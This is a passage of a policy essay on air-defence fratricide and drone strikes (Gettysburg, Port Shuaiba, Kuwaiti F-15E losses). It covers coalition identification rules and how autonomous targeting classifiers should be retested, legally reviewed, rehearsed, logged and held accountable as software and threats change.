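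Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. No single fault looked serious enough to stop operations, but a directive can limit how many are tolerated at once: "If two or more identification aids are degraded, the air-defence commander tells the carrier, and no ship fires at a possible aircraft until the carrier confirms that it is not one of its own." A ship defending itself against a missile at close range would need an exception, and Gettysburg's crew could well have thought that the exception applied to them.

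### A drone that nobody detected

Fourteen months later, American forces in Kuwait suffered the opposite error. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port south of Kuwait City, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30.

The Army gave its report to the families of the dead, and the Associated Press obtained a copy on 2 December. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) carries the agency's account. Soldiers had sheltered in bunkers from 7 a.m. until a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38. They took off their helmets and went back to work, and about 20 minutes later the drone came through the roof. Radar had not detected it, and no alarm had sounded. Soldiers heard an unfamiliar noise for about ten seconds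 before the impact, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, which carries ABC News reporting.

Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) reports that military briefers told the families the drone used new technology and was "undetectable" at the time. It was a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically onto the building, which may have made it hard to detect. But the type was not entirely new, as Russia had used similar drones against Ukraine, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*.

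The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties and that all US bases in Kuwait had layered defences against missiles and drones. Soldiers who were there disagree. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of press reports, says that the only American air defence at the port was a Patriot system poorly suited to shooting down drones. IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait* reports that the unit had asked for more drone protection the week before but never received it. The Army's claim of layered defences could be true of Kuwait as a whole without showing how well this port was protected. The inquiry was meant to establish facts rather than wrongdoing, so the fact that it recommended no discipline does not settle whether commanders ignored warnings.

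There was no track to fire at, so more permissive rules of engagement would not have saved anyone. Nor did an autonomous weapon make a mistake, since no system had evaluated the drone as a target and rejected it. Anews also mentions a report in The Atlantic that Pentagon leaders had turned down advice to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the region. The interceptors might have helped, but only alongside a sensor that could find the target.

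Different orders could have helped protect people on the ground. A radar-based all-clear means only that radar has detected nothing. If commanders know that their sensors may miss a small drone in a steep dive, they can end the alarm in stages, keeping helmets on and as few people as possible in weakly built offices until the wider raid is over. This is hard to sustain in a war where alarms sound day and night and supply troops have to work. But by the Army's count, Iran launched thousands of drones, and even defences that stopped 99 percent of them would have let ten through for every thousand launched.

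### Three F-15Es and two sets of rules

The same month, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, reportedly because a Kuwaiti fighter pilot took them for enemies. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that a pilot who had ejected in the Kuwaiti incident was shot down again over Iran about a month later, this time by a surface-to-air missile.

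If a pilot fired, a human decided to shoot, and orders that covered only ground-based missile batteries would not have applied. The losses alone do not show that the two countries' identification procedures differed, or that a difference caused the losses. The Kuwait incidents do raise the question of whose rules protect an aircraft flying through airspace that two countries defend, a problem Gettysburg's crew did not have.

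Mistakes between allies had happened in the region before. According to the article that Ubiratã Online reposted, a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in February 2024, and the missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

Suppose fighters from a second country join the defence of the fictional port. Each of the differences below would be reasonable within one force.

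| Question | First country | Second country | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a missing IFF reply mean? | Nothing by itself | Enough to fire under "weapons free" | A pilot with a dead transponder is safe in one sector and a target in the next |
| When do the IFF codes change? | Midnight Zulu | Midnight local time | For three hours a day, friends fail each other's queries |
| Who may declare a crewed aircraft hostile? | The regional air-defence commander | The fighter pilot | One side fires while the other is still asking |
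| How do crews learn about returning aircraft? | Updates over a data link | A printed schedule each morning | Jets with a new task come back at a time or by a route that nobody expects |

When a friendly aircraft crosses sectors defended by two countries, the looser rule of engagement largely determines its risk of being shot down. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 returns with an unnoticed IFF fault that stops it from replying. The first country fires only if the aircraft also fails a second, unrelated check, which wrongly fails one friendly aircraft in 100, so it would fire on one in 10,000. The second country fires on a missing reply alone. An aircraft that crosses both sectors therefore faces a risk of about one in 100, and making the first country's check ten times better would barely change that risk.

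Identical ROE would solve this, but the two governments may have good reasons for the differences. A joint tactical directive is easier to agree on and can be narrower. For the port, it would put both forces' code changes on Zulu time, give every returning aircraft a protected route, and require each force to tell the other about its IFF and data-link faults. It would also apply the stricter rule to anything that could be a crewed aircraft, so that neither country fires at such an aircraft in shared airspace until the regional commander has asked both whether it is theirs.

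The directive can let each country engage small drones under its own rules. After a strike like the one at Port Shuaiba, no government is likely to accept a rule that requires its crews to call an ally before shooting at a Shahed. But this exception is safe only if crews can reliably tell a drone from a jet, and Gettysburg's crew mistook two fighters for missiles despite having a far more capable radar than the port's. The exception should therefore cover only objects that a camera or lookout has confirmed as drones, even though fog may make it impossible to confirm any.

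## Keeping the rules current as software, sensors and enemy tactics change

The port's directives and playbook describe the battery, its surroundings and its enemy as they were when the engineers finished testing. All three keep changing, often without anyone telling the drafter.

When a manufacturer retrains a classifier on new examples, the new version makes different mistakes. A new sensor can have the same effect even if the software is unchanged, as Lenhard and colleagues found with a second thermal camera. Wear is slower and easier to miss. Salt builds up on the camera window, a storm shifts the radar mount by half a degree, and a worn gun barrel scatters rounds more widely than the edges of the no-fire sector allow for. Moving the battery to another harbour will also change the false alarm rate, because the local gulls and flying clubs are different.

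The enemy can make a rule unworkable by changing its weapons, even if the battery stays the same. The port's crew has 75 seconds to decide about a drone that flies at 50 metres per second. A jet-powered drone flying at 100 metres per second covers the same five kilometres in 50 seconds. Classification and the interceptor's flight still take 25 of those seconds, which leaves 25 for the decision, or five for each of five drones. A proper check takes 15 seconds, so last month's approval rule now amounts to automatic fire.

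### An upgrade that breaks a rule

Suppose the manufacturer delivers a new classifier that catches more drones. The table applies the classifier's test results to the port's busy day, when 20 of the 200 tracks are hostile.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 98% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 4% |
| Correct "hostile" calls | 19 | 19.6 |
| Missed drones | 1 | 0.4 |
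| False "hostile" calls | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Share of "hostile" calls that are right | 84% | 73% |

The new version misses fewer than half as many drones as the old one, as the manufacturer can truthfully advertise, but it makes six more false calls for every additional drone it catches. On a quiet day, with one drone among 200 tracks, the share of its calls that are correct falls from 19% to 11%.

Several of the port's rules no longer do what their author intended. In the closed seaward sector, about one automatic activation in 50, up from one in 100, would now lead to a shot at something harmless. The trigger of three unconfirmed "hostile" labels in an hour would go off in ordinary traffic about once in 12 days instead of once in 12 weeks, and the crew might learn to ignore it. The minimum score of 0.9 may also no longer set the same standard, because a retrained model can give the same object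 a different score.

Engineers can check whether the new version is worse by raising its threshold until the false alarm rate is back at 2% and then measuring how many drones it detects. If it still detects more than 95%, the new version is better than the old one and only its threshold was set wrong.

### A procedure for changes

The port's tactical directive can cover many changes in software, sensors and enemy tactics in one paragraph: "The battery may use automatic mode with classifier 4.1 and camera B, in the conditions listed in test annex 3. With any other version or camera, the crew approves each shot. This permission ends on 31 March."

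The version number has to identify the trained model and its settings as well as the program around them, since a manufacturer can replace the model without changing the program. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 similarly requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. At the start of each watch, the console at the port compares the installed version with the one in the directive and keeps automatic mode off if they differ.

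After every update, the engineers repeat a fixed set of tests. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. One reason is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns something new loses an earlier ability. A classifier retrained on jet drones might get worse at recognising helicopters, and a test that used only jet drones would not reveal the decline.

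A small test is a weak check on the false alarm rate. If the engineers replay 300 recorded harmless tracks and allow up to ten false alarms, a version with a 4% false alarm rate will pass about a third of the time. With 1,000 tracks and a limit of 28, it will pass only about 3% of the time. The port records 180 harmless objects a day, so it can collect 1,000 tracks in under six days.

It helps even more to run both versions on the same recordings and examine every object whose label changed. If three light aircraft have gone from "aircraft" to "hostile", the engineers should stop the update regardless of the totals. The port should also withhold some recordings from the manufacturer so that it can't tune the model to pass. Replays test only the software, so the crew still has to fly its own drone across the sector to check for a dirty sensor window or a shifted mount.

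Someone must be able to suspend the system when a test or a watch goes badly. JSP 936 requires users to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The port's authority table already lets the battery commander withdraw the system. But a fault in an update affects every battery that has installed it, so the force commander's chief test engineer also needs the power to suspend automatic mode on all of them. A single suspension order could then weaken the defence of several ports at once, so each battery keeps the previous version and its rules ready to restore.

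An expiry date helps catch changes that nobody reported, such as wear or a new flying club. When the port's permission lapses, the crew goes back to approving each shot, so the harbour is still defended if someone forgets to sign the renewal. Because staff may renew the rule out of habit, the directive requires a recent test result with each renewal. Higher-level policy has changed much more slowly. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters in 2023 that the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, according to Breaking Defense.

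Crews need a briefing that describes what they will see, not a vague phrase such as "improved detection performance." A watch officer who reads "This version calls light aircraft hostile twice as often, mostly when they fly straight at the camera" knows where to look, especially if the briefing includes ten pictures of the new mistakes. Anyone who joins the watch later needs the same briefing. On USS Gettysburg, the operators who had just come on duty did not know about the IFF fault.

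### Fast updates against full review

Waiting for tests can also let more drones through. If the enemy introduces a drone that the old classifier detects only 60% of the time, and half of each day's 20 drones are of the new type, the battery misses 4.5 drones a day instead of one, or 35 more over a ten-day review. If the port instead installs an untested update that fixes the problem but doubles the false alarm rate, it gets 36 more false "hostile" calls over the same ten days.

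The effect of those 36 false calls depends on the operating mode. If officers have time to check each track, most false calls take up only a few seconds of their attention. In automatic mode, each could lead to a shot. The port can therefore install an urgent update quickly for recommendations and approved shots, and leave automatic mode off until the tests are complete. This compromise fails when a raid is so fast that officers approve shots without properly checking the tracks, which the directive already treats as automatic fire.

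The amount of checking should also depend on what has changed:

| Change | Who clears it | What has to come first | Until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model of camera replaces a broken one | Battery commander | Alignment check and test drone | Automatic mode off |
| Update that should not affect classification | Force commander's test engineer | Replay of recorded tracks, with no changed labels | Old version stays in use |
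| Retrained classifier | Force commander | Replay, a week running alongside the old version without control of the gun, and a check with the lawyer | Crew approves each shot if the update is urgent; otherwise the old version stays |
| New target type, new kind of sensor or new firing mode | National authority | Full tests and a legal weapon review | New function disabled |

The second row needs a replay because manufacturers can be wrong about what an update affects. For instance, a change to how the software compresses camera images might blur the detail that distinguishes a gull from a drone.

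In late September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up reviews and approvals of counter-drone systems. *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department press release reprinted by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, describes the memorandum's main terms. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk". Officials may grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports a low or manageable risk.

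Time-limited approval is similar to the port's expiry date and seems a good idea. The rule on repeat reviews is also reasonable, but it works only if somebody has already run the tests. A doubled false alarm rate is surely a new risk, and nobody could learn about it from the manufacturer's list of improvements.

The incentives favor approving updates. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a corrected version dated 5 November directs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a counter-drone task force. An official who blocks a bad update therefore leaves a record of obstruction, but one who approves it may leave no comparable record until the system shoots at something harmless. The port's log could balance this by counting the drones missed while an update waited and the false calls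 made after it was installed.

### Legal weapon reviews

In a legal weapon review, a state checks whether its forces can lawfully use a new or altered weapon before fielding it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a review whenever a party studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The party must determine whether international law would prohibit using it in some or all circumstances. A commander can still unlawfully use a weapon that has passed review, so the review does not replace the judgement required for each attack.

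More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including the United Kingdom and Australia. The United States, Israel, India and Iran are not, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty obligation. U.S. policy still requires legal reviews, and the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires them for planned modifications of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons as well as for purchases.

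The article refers to a "new" weapon and does not mention software updates. On a narrow reading, a state must repeat the review only when a change gives the weapon a new function or effect, such as the ability to attack boats. This reading has practical appeal because a manufacturer may send an update every week, and a small team of lawyers that had to review every one would soon be approving them without reading them.

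On a broader reading, a change in performance can be enough to require a new review. The original reviewer concluded that the port's gun could distinguish drones from aircraft partly because tests showed a 2% false alarm rate. At 4%, the gun has the same function, but part of the evidence for that conclusion no longer applies. The hardest case is a system that keeps learning in use, because its performance could move outside the range the lawyers reviewed without any update to alert them.

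The broader reading is better for targeting software, as long as it does not lead to a full review of every patch. The reviewer can write down how far the system may change before the review stops being valid. At the port, the limits might cover the two listed drone types, the seaward sector and the highest false alarm rate accepted for aircraft. The engineers then test the system against these limits after each update, and call the lawyer if a result falls outside them or if they cannot tell whether it does.

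Legal reviews need to be independent as well as fast. According to Vincent, Hegseth's corrected memorandum sends completed reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of the counter-drone task force. The earlier version sent them through a deputy general counsel. The task force's adviser may know the systems better, but works for an organisation whose purpose is to field them.

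### What three defence departments require

The American directive, Britain's JSP 936 and the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (March 2026) treat change quite differently.

| | United States (2023) | United Kingdom (November 2024) | Australia (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an update | Tests that critical safety features have not degraded; the operational test director can order more for each new operating state | Tests of existing and new behaviour | General duty of testing and ongoing assurance, with no specific rule on updates |
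| Legal review | Covers planned modifications | Legal advice at the start and at later relevant stages | Early legal advice on whether and when Article 36 requires a review |
| Monitoring | Watch the design and surroundings for changes that call for more tests | Watch performance and surroundings "at an appropriate rate" | A named officer monitors and reports on unintended bias and harm |
| Rules of engagement | Commanders must follow them and use the weapon consistently with its testing | Integration may require an assessment of the effect on them | No mention |

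The American text also requires a new review by senior officials if a change takes a previously approved weapon outside the scope of its approval, whether the change is to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures. Including countermeasures is sensible because the risk a weapon poses can change when only the enemy has changed. But the text's phrase "substantially differ" leaves room for argument. If the port battery used the exemption for supervised local defence, its updates would get only ordinary testing and legal review. The exemption would not cover using the battery to hunt launch sites inland. In June the White House ordered yearly reviews of the directive, which would come much closer to matching the pace at which the software changes.

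JSP 936 gives a drafter the clearest instructions on retesting. It requires fresh proof of performance after substantive changes, including changes to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system, that a busy unit might not think of as changes to the weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence described the document in 2025 as its principal policy framework for adopting AI responsibly, but the cover note calls it in many ways an "ideal end state", with many of the supporting tools still in development. The note tells teams that cannot yet comply to plan how they will. The guidance in Part 2 was not public, according to a July 2025 copy of an ethics tool developed with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory. The ministry promised to review the document at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026.

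Australia's policy is much shorter and focuses on people's responsibilities. One identifiable official is accountable for a system at each stage of its life and must document its risks and limits before handing it on. This would help when an update passes from a manufacturer to an engineer to a battery. The policy also goes further on legal review than the Australian Government's 2025 statement to the UN, which used the wording of Article 36 to promise reviews during "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The March policy directs staff to seek advice as required throughout the life cycle, which would include updates after adoption.

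The policy also requires that people be able to trace how a system's inputs lead to its outputs. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, an opinion article, argues that this will be difficult for systems designed to learn in the field, including some used in electronic warfare (EW). The objection is fair for a jammer that has to adapt to an unfamiliar radar, but weaker for a gun's classifier, because a rule can't be tied to a specific version of a model that changes every night. The port lets its equipment collect data continuously but freezes the classifier between tested updates.

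### Rehearsing with faults

A crew that has practised only with working equipment has not practised the degraded states. JSP 936 calls for training with edge cases that stress the human-machine team and force it to use fallback procedures. This requires a simulator that can produce those cases, which the Patriot trainer in Kuwait did not have. Somebody has to pay for one, so the port's buyers should put fault injection in the contract.

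In each rehearsal at the port, the trainer replays a recorded evening on the real consoles, with the weapons physically disconnected, and adds faults without warning: a patrol aircraft stops answering IFF, the heading drifts by two degrees, and the link to headquarters fails and comes back with one friendly track missing. The trainer records how long the crew takes to declare the right state, whether it tells the control tower, and which sources it keeps trusting.

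The crew rehearses after every update that changes what the display shows, before automatic mode resumes. It also rehearses about once a month on an ordinary watch. Surprise drills are risky because a crew that expects them may dismiss a real warning as another exercise, and a simulated track left in the system could lead to a real shot. A second battery should cover the port during the drill, and the trainer should announce on every channel when the drill ends.

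### Records and warning signs

The log should let an investigator reconstruct what the crew knew and which rules applied. It needs:

- the versions of the software, the model and the orders in force;
- every label and score, with the sensor data behind it;
- each change of mode or state, and who made it;
- each approval, refusal or stop, and how many seconds the officer took;
- faults, including those the equipment detected by itself.

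Because failed recorders left the F/A-18 shootdown partly unexplained, a failed recorder at the port keeps automatic mode off.

Auditors can compare how often officers reject a "hostile" label with how often the label is expected to be wrong. With the old classifier, about 16% of "hostile" labels on a busy day were false, so officers who checked well would have rejected about that share. With the new one, they should reject about 27%. A rate of 50% suggests that the system is doing worse than in its tests, or that the crew has stopped believing it. If the rate is still 16% after the update, that is more worrying, because the officers are probably approving the additional mistakes.

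Approval times can also show that officers are skipping the full check, for example if it takes 15 seconds but half the log entries show four. Some quick approvals are legitimate, such as when a lookout has already reported a drone, so auditors should replay a sample of them before drawing conclusions.

Comparing the equipment's log with the crew's reports can reveal unreported faults. If the port's IFF fails 11 times a day, as Gettysburg's identification systems reportedly did, and the crew reports one failure a week, the directive's assumptions about IFF are already wrong.

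Workarounds are harder to count, so an auditor has to sit through a night watch to see them. A crew might tape over an alarm, keep a handwritten list of helicopters that the system always gets wrong, or switch to a private messaging group because the official telephone takes too long. This is sometimes carelessness, but more often, probably, a rule has become impossible to follow and the crew has found another way to do the job. If a commander punishes the first person who admits to a workaround, nobody else will report one, so the port treats each report as a request to change the rule.

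### Who answers for an outdated rule

The port's directive permits automatic mode in visibility above three kilometres. If it had not also named a software version, the battery commander could have obeyed it without knowing that the software had been updated, and the gun could have shot down a light aircraft that the old version would have recognised.

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever officer made the mistake, and may owe compensation if the shot broke the law. Individual guilt is much harder to establish. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, and an honest mistake is usually not a war crime.

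Courts have also differed on the mental state a crime requires. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. On command responsibility, the tribunal asked whether a commander had information that should have prompted an inquiry, while judges at the International Criminal Court have read "should have known" as a more active duty to find out. If these tests were applied by analogy to the port, a commander who never asked about updates might escape blame under the first, but under the second the failure to ask could itself be the fault.

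Outside criminal law, one view places most of the responsibility on the commander, who chose to use the weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense tells senior regional commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' testing and approval as well as with the ROE. On that view, a commander who obeys the visibility limit is still responsible for using an untested version. The appeal of this view is that someone is always accountable, which gives commanders a reason to ask questions.

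An outdated rule can be harsh on an officer who had no means of knowing it was out of date. An article on The Cove imagines a commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike and no standard for the decision. The strike goes well, but the article attributes that to luck, because the commander had to invent the process. An officer with an outdated rule may be worse off than that commander, since a written rule gives the impression that somebody has already thought the matter through.

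The UK Ministry of Defence holds that the operator of an AI system is not solely responsible for its behaviour, and requires named people to answer for the various contributions to the outcome. Critics, including Human Rights Watch, warn of an accountability gap, in which so many people contribute to an autonomous weapon's mistake that none of them did enough wrong to be punished.

Past cases do not settle who should be held responsible. The Tornado inquiries led to no punishment, while the Navy held Gettysburg's captain responsible for a choice that investigators considered unreasonable. The right test for the port also seems to be whether the choice was reasonable given the information available. A commander who ignored a notice about the update, or a week of strange labels, should be held responsible for the shot. If no notice came and the display looked normal, most of the fault lies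 with whoever installed the update or left the rule in force.

Shared responsibility works only if each rule has a specific person responsible for it. The port's directive gives each technical rule an owner, identified by position, whom the manufacturer must notify before it installs anything. The owner then either signs that the rule still fits, with the test results attached, or suspends the rule. If the manufacturer fails to notify the owner, the console's version check should keep automatic mode off. A manufacturer that also left the version number unchanged could get past both safeguards, and the government's best remedy might then be a claim for breach of contract.
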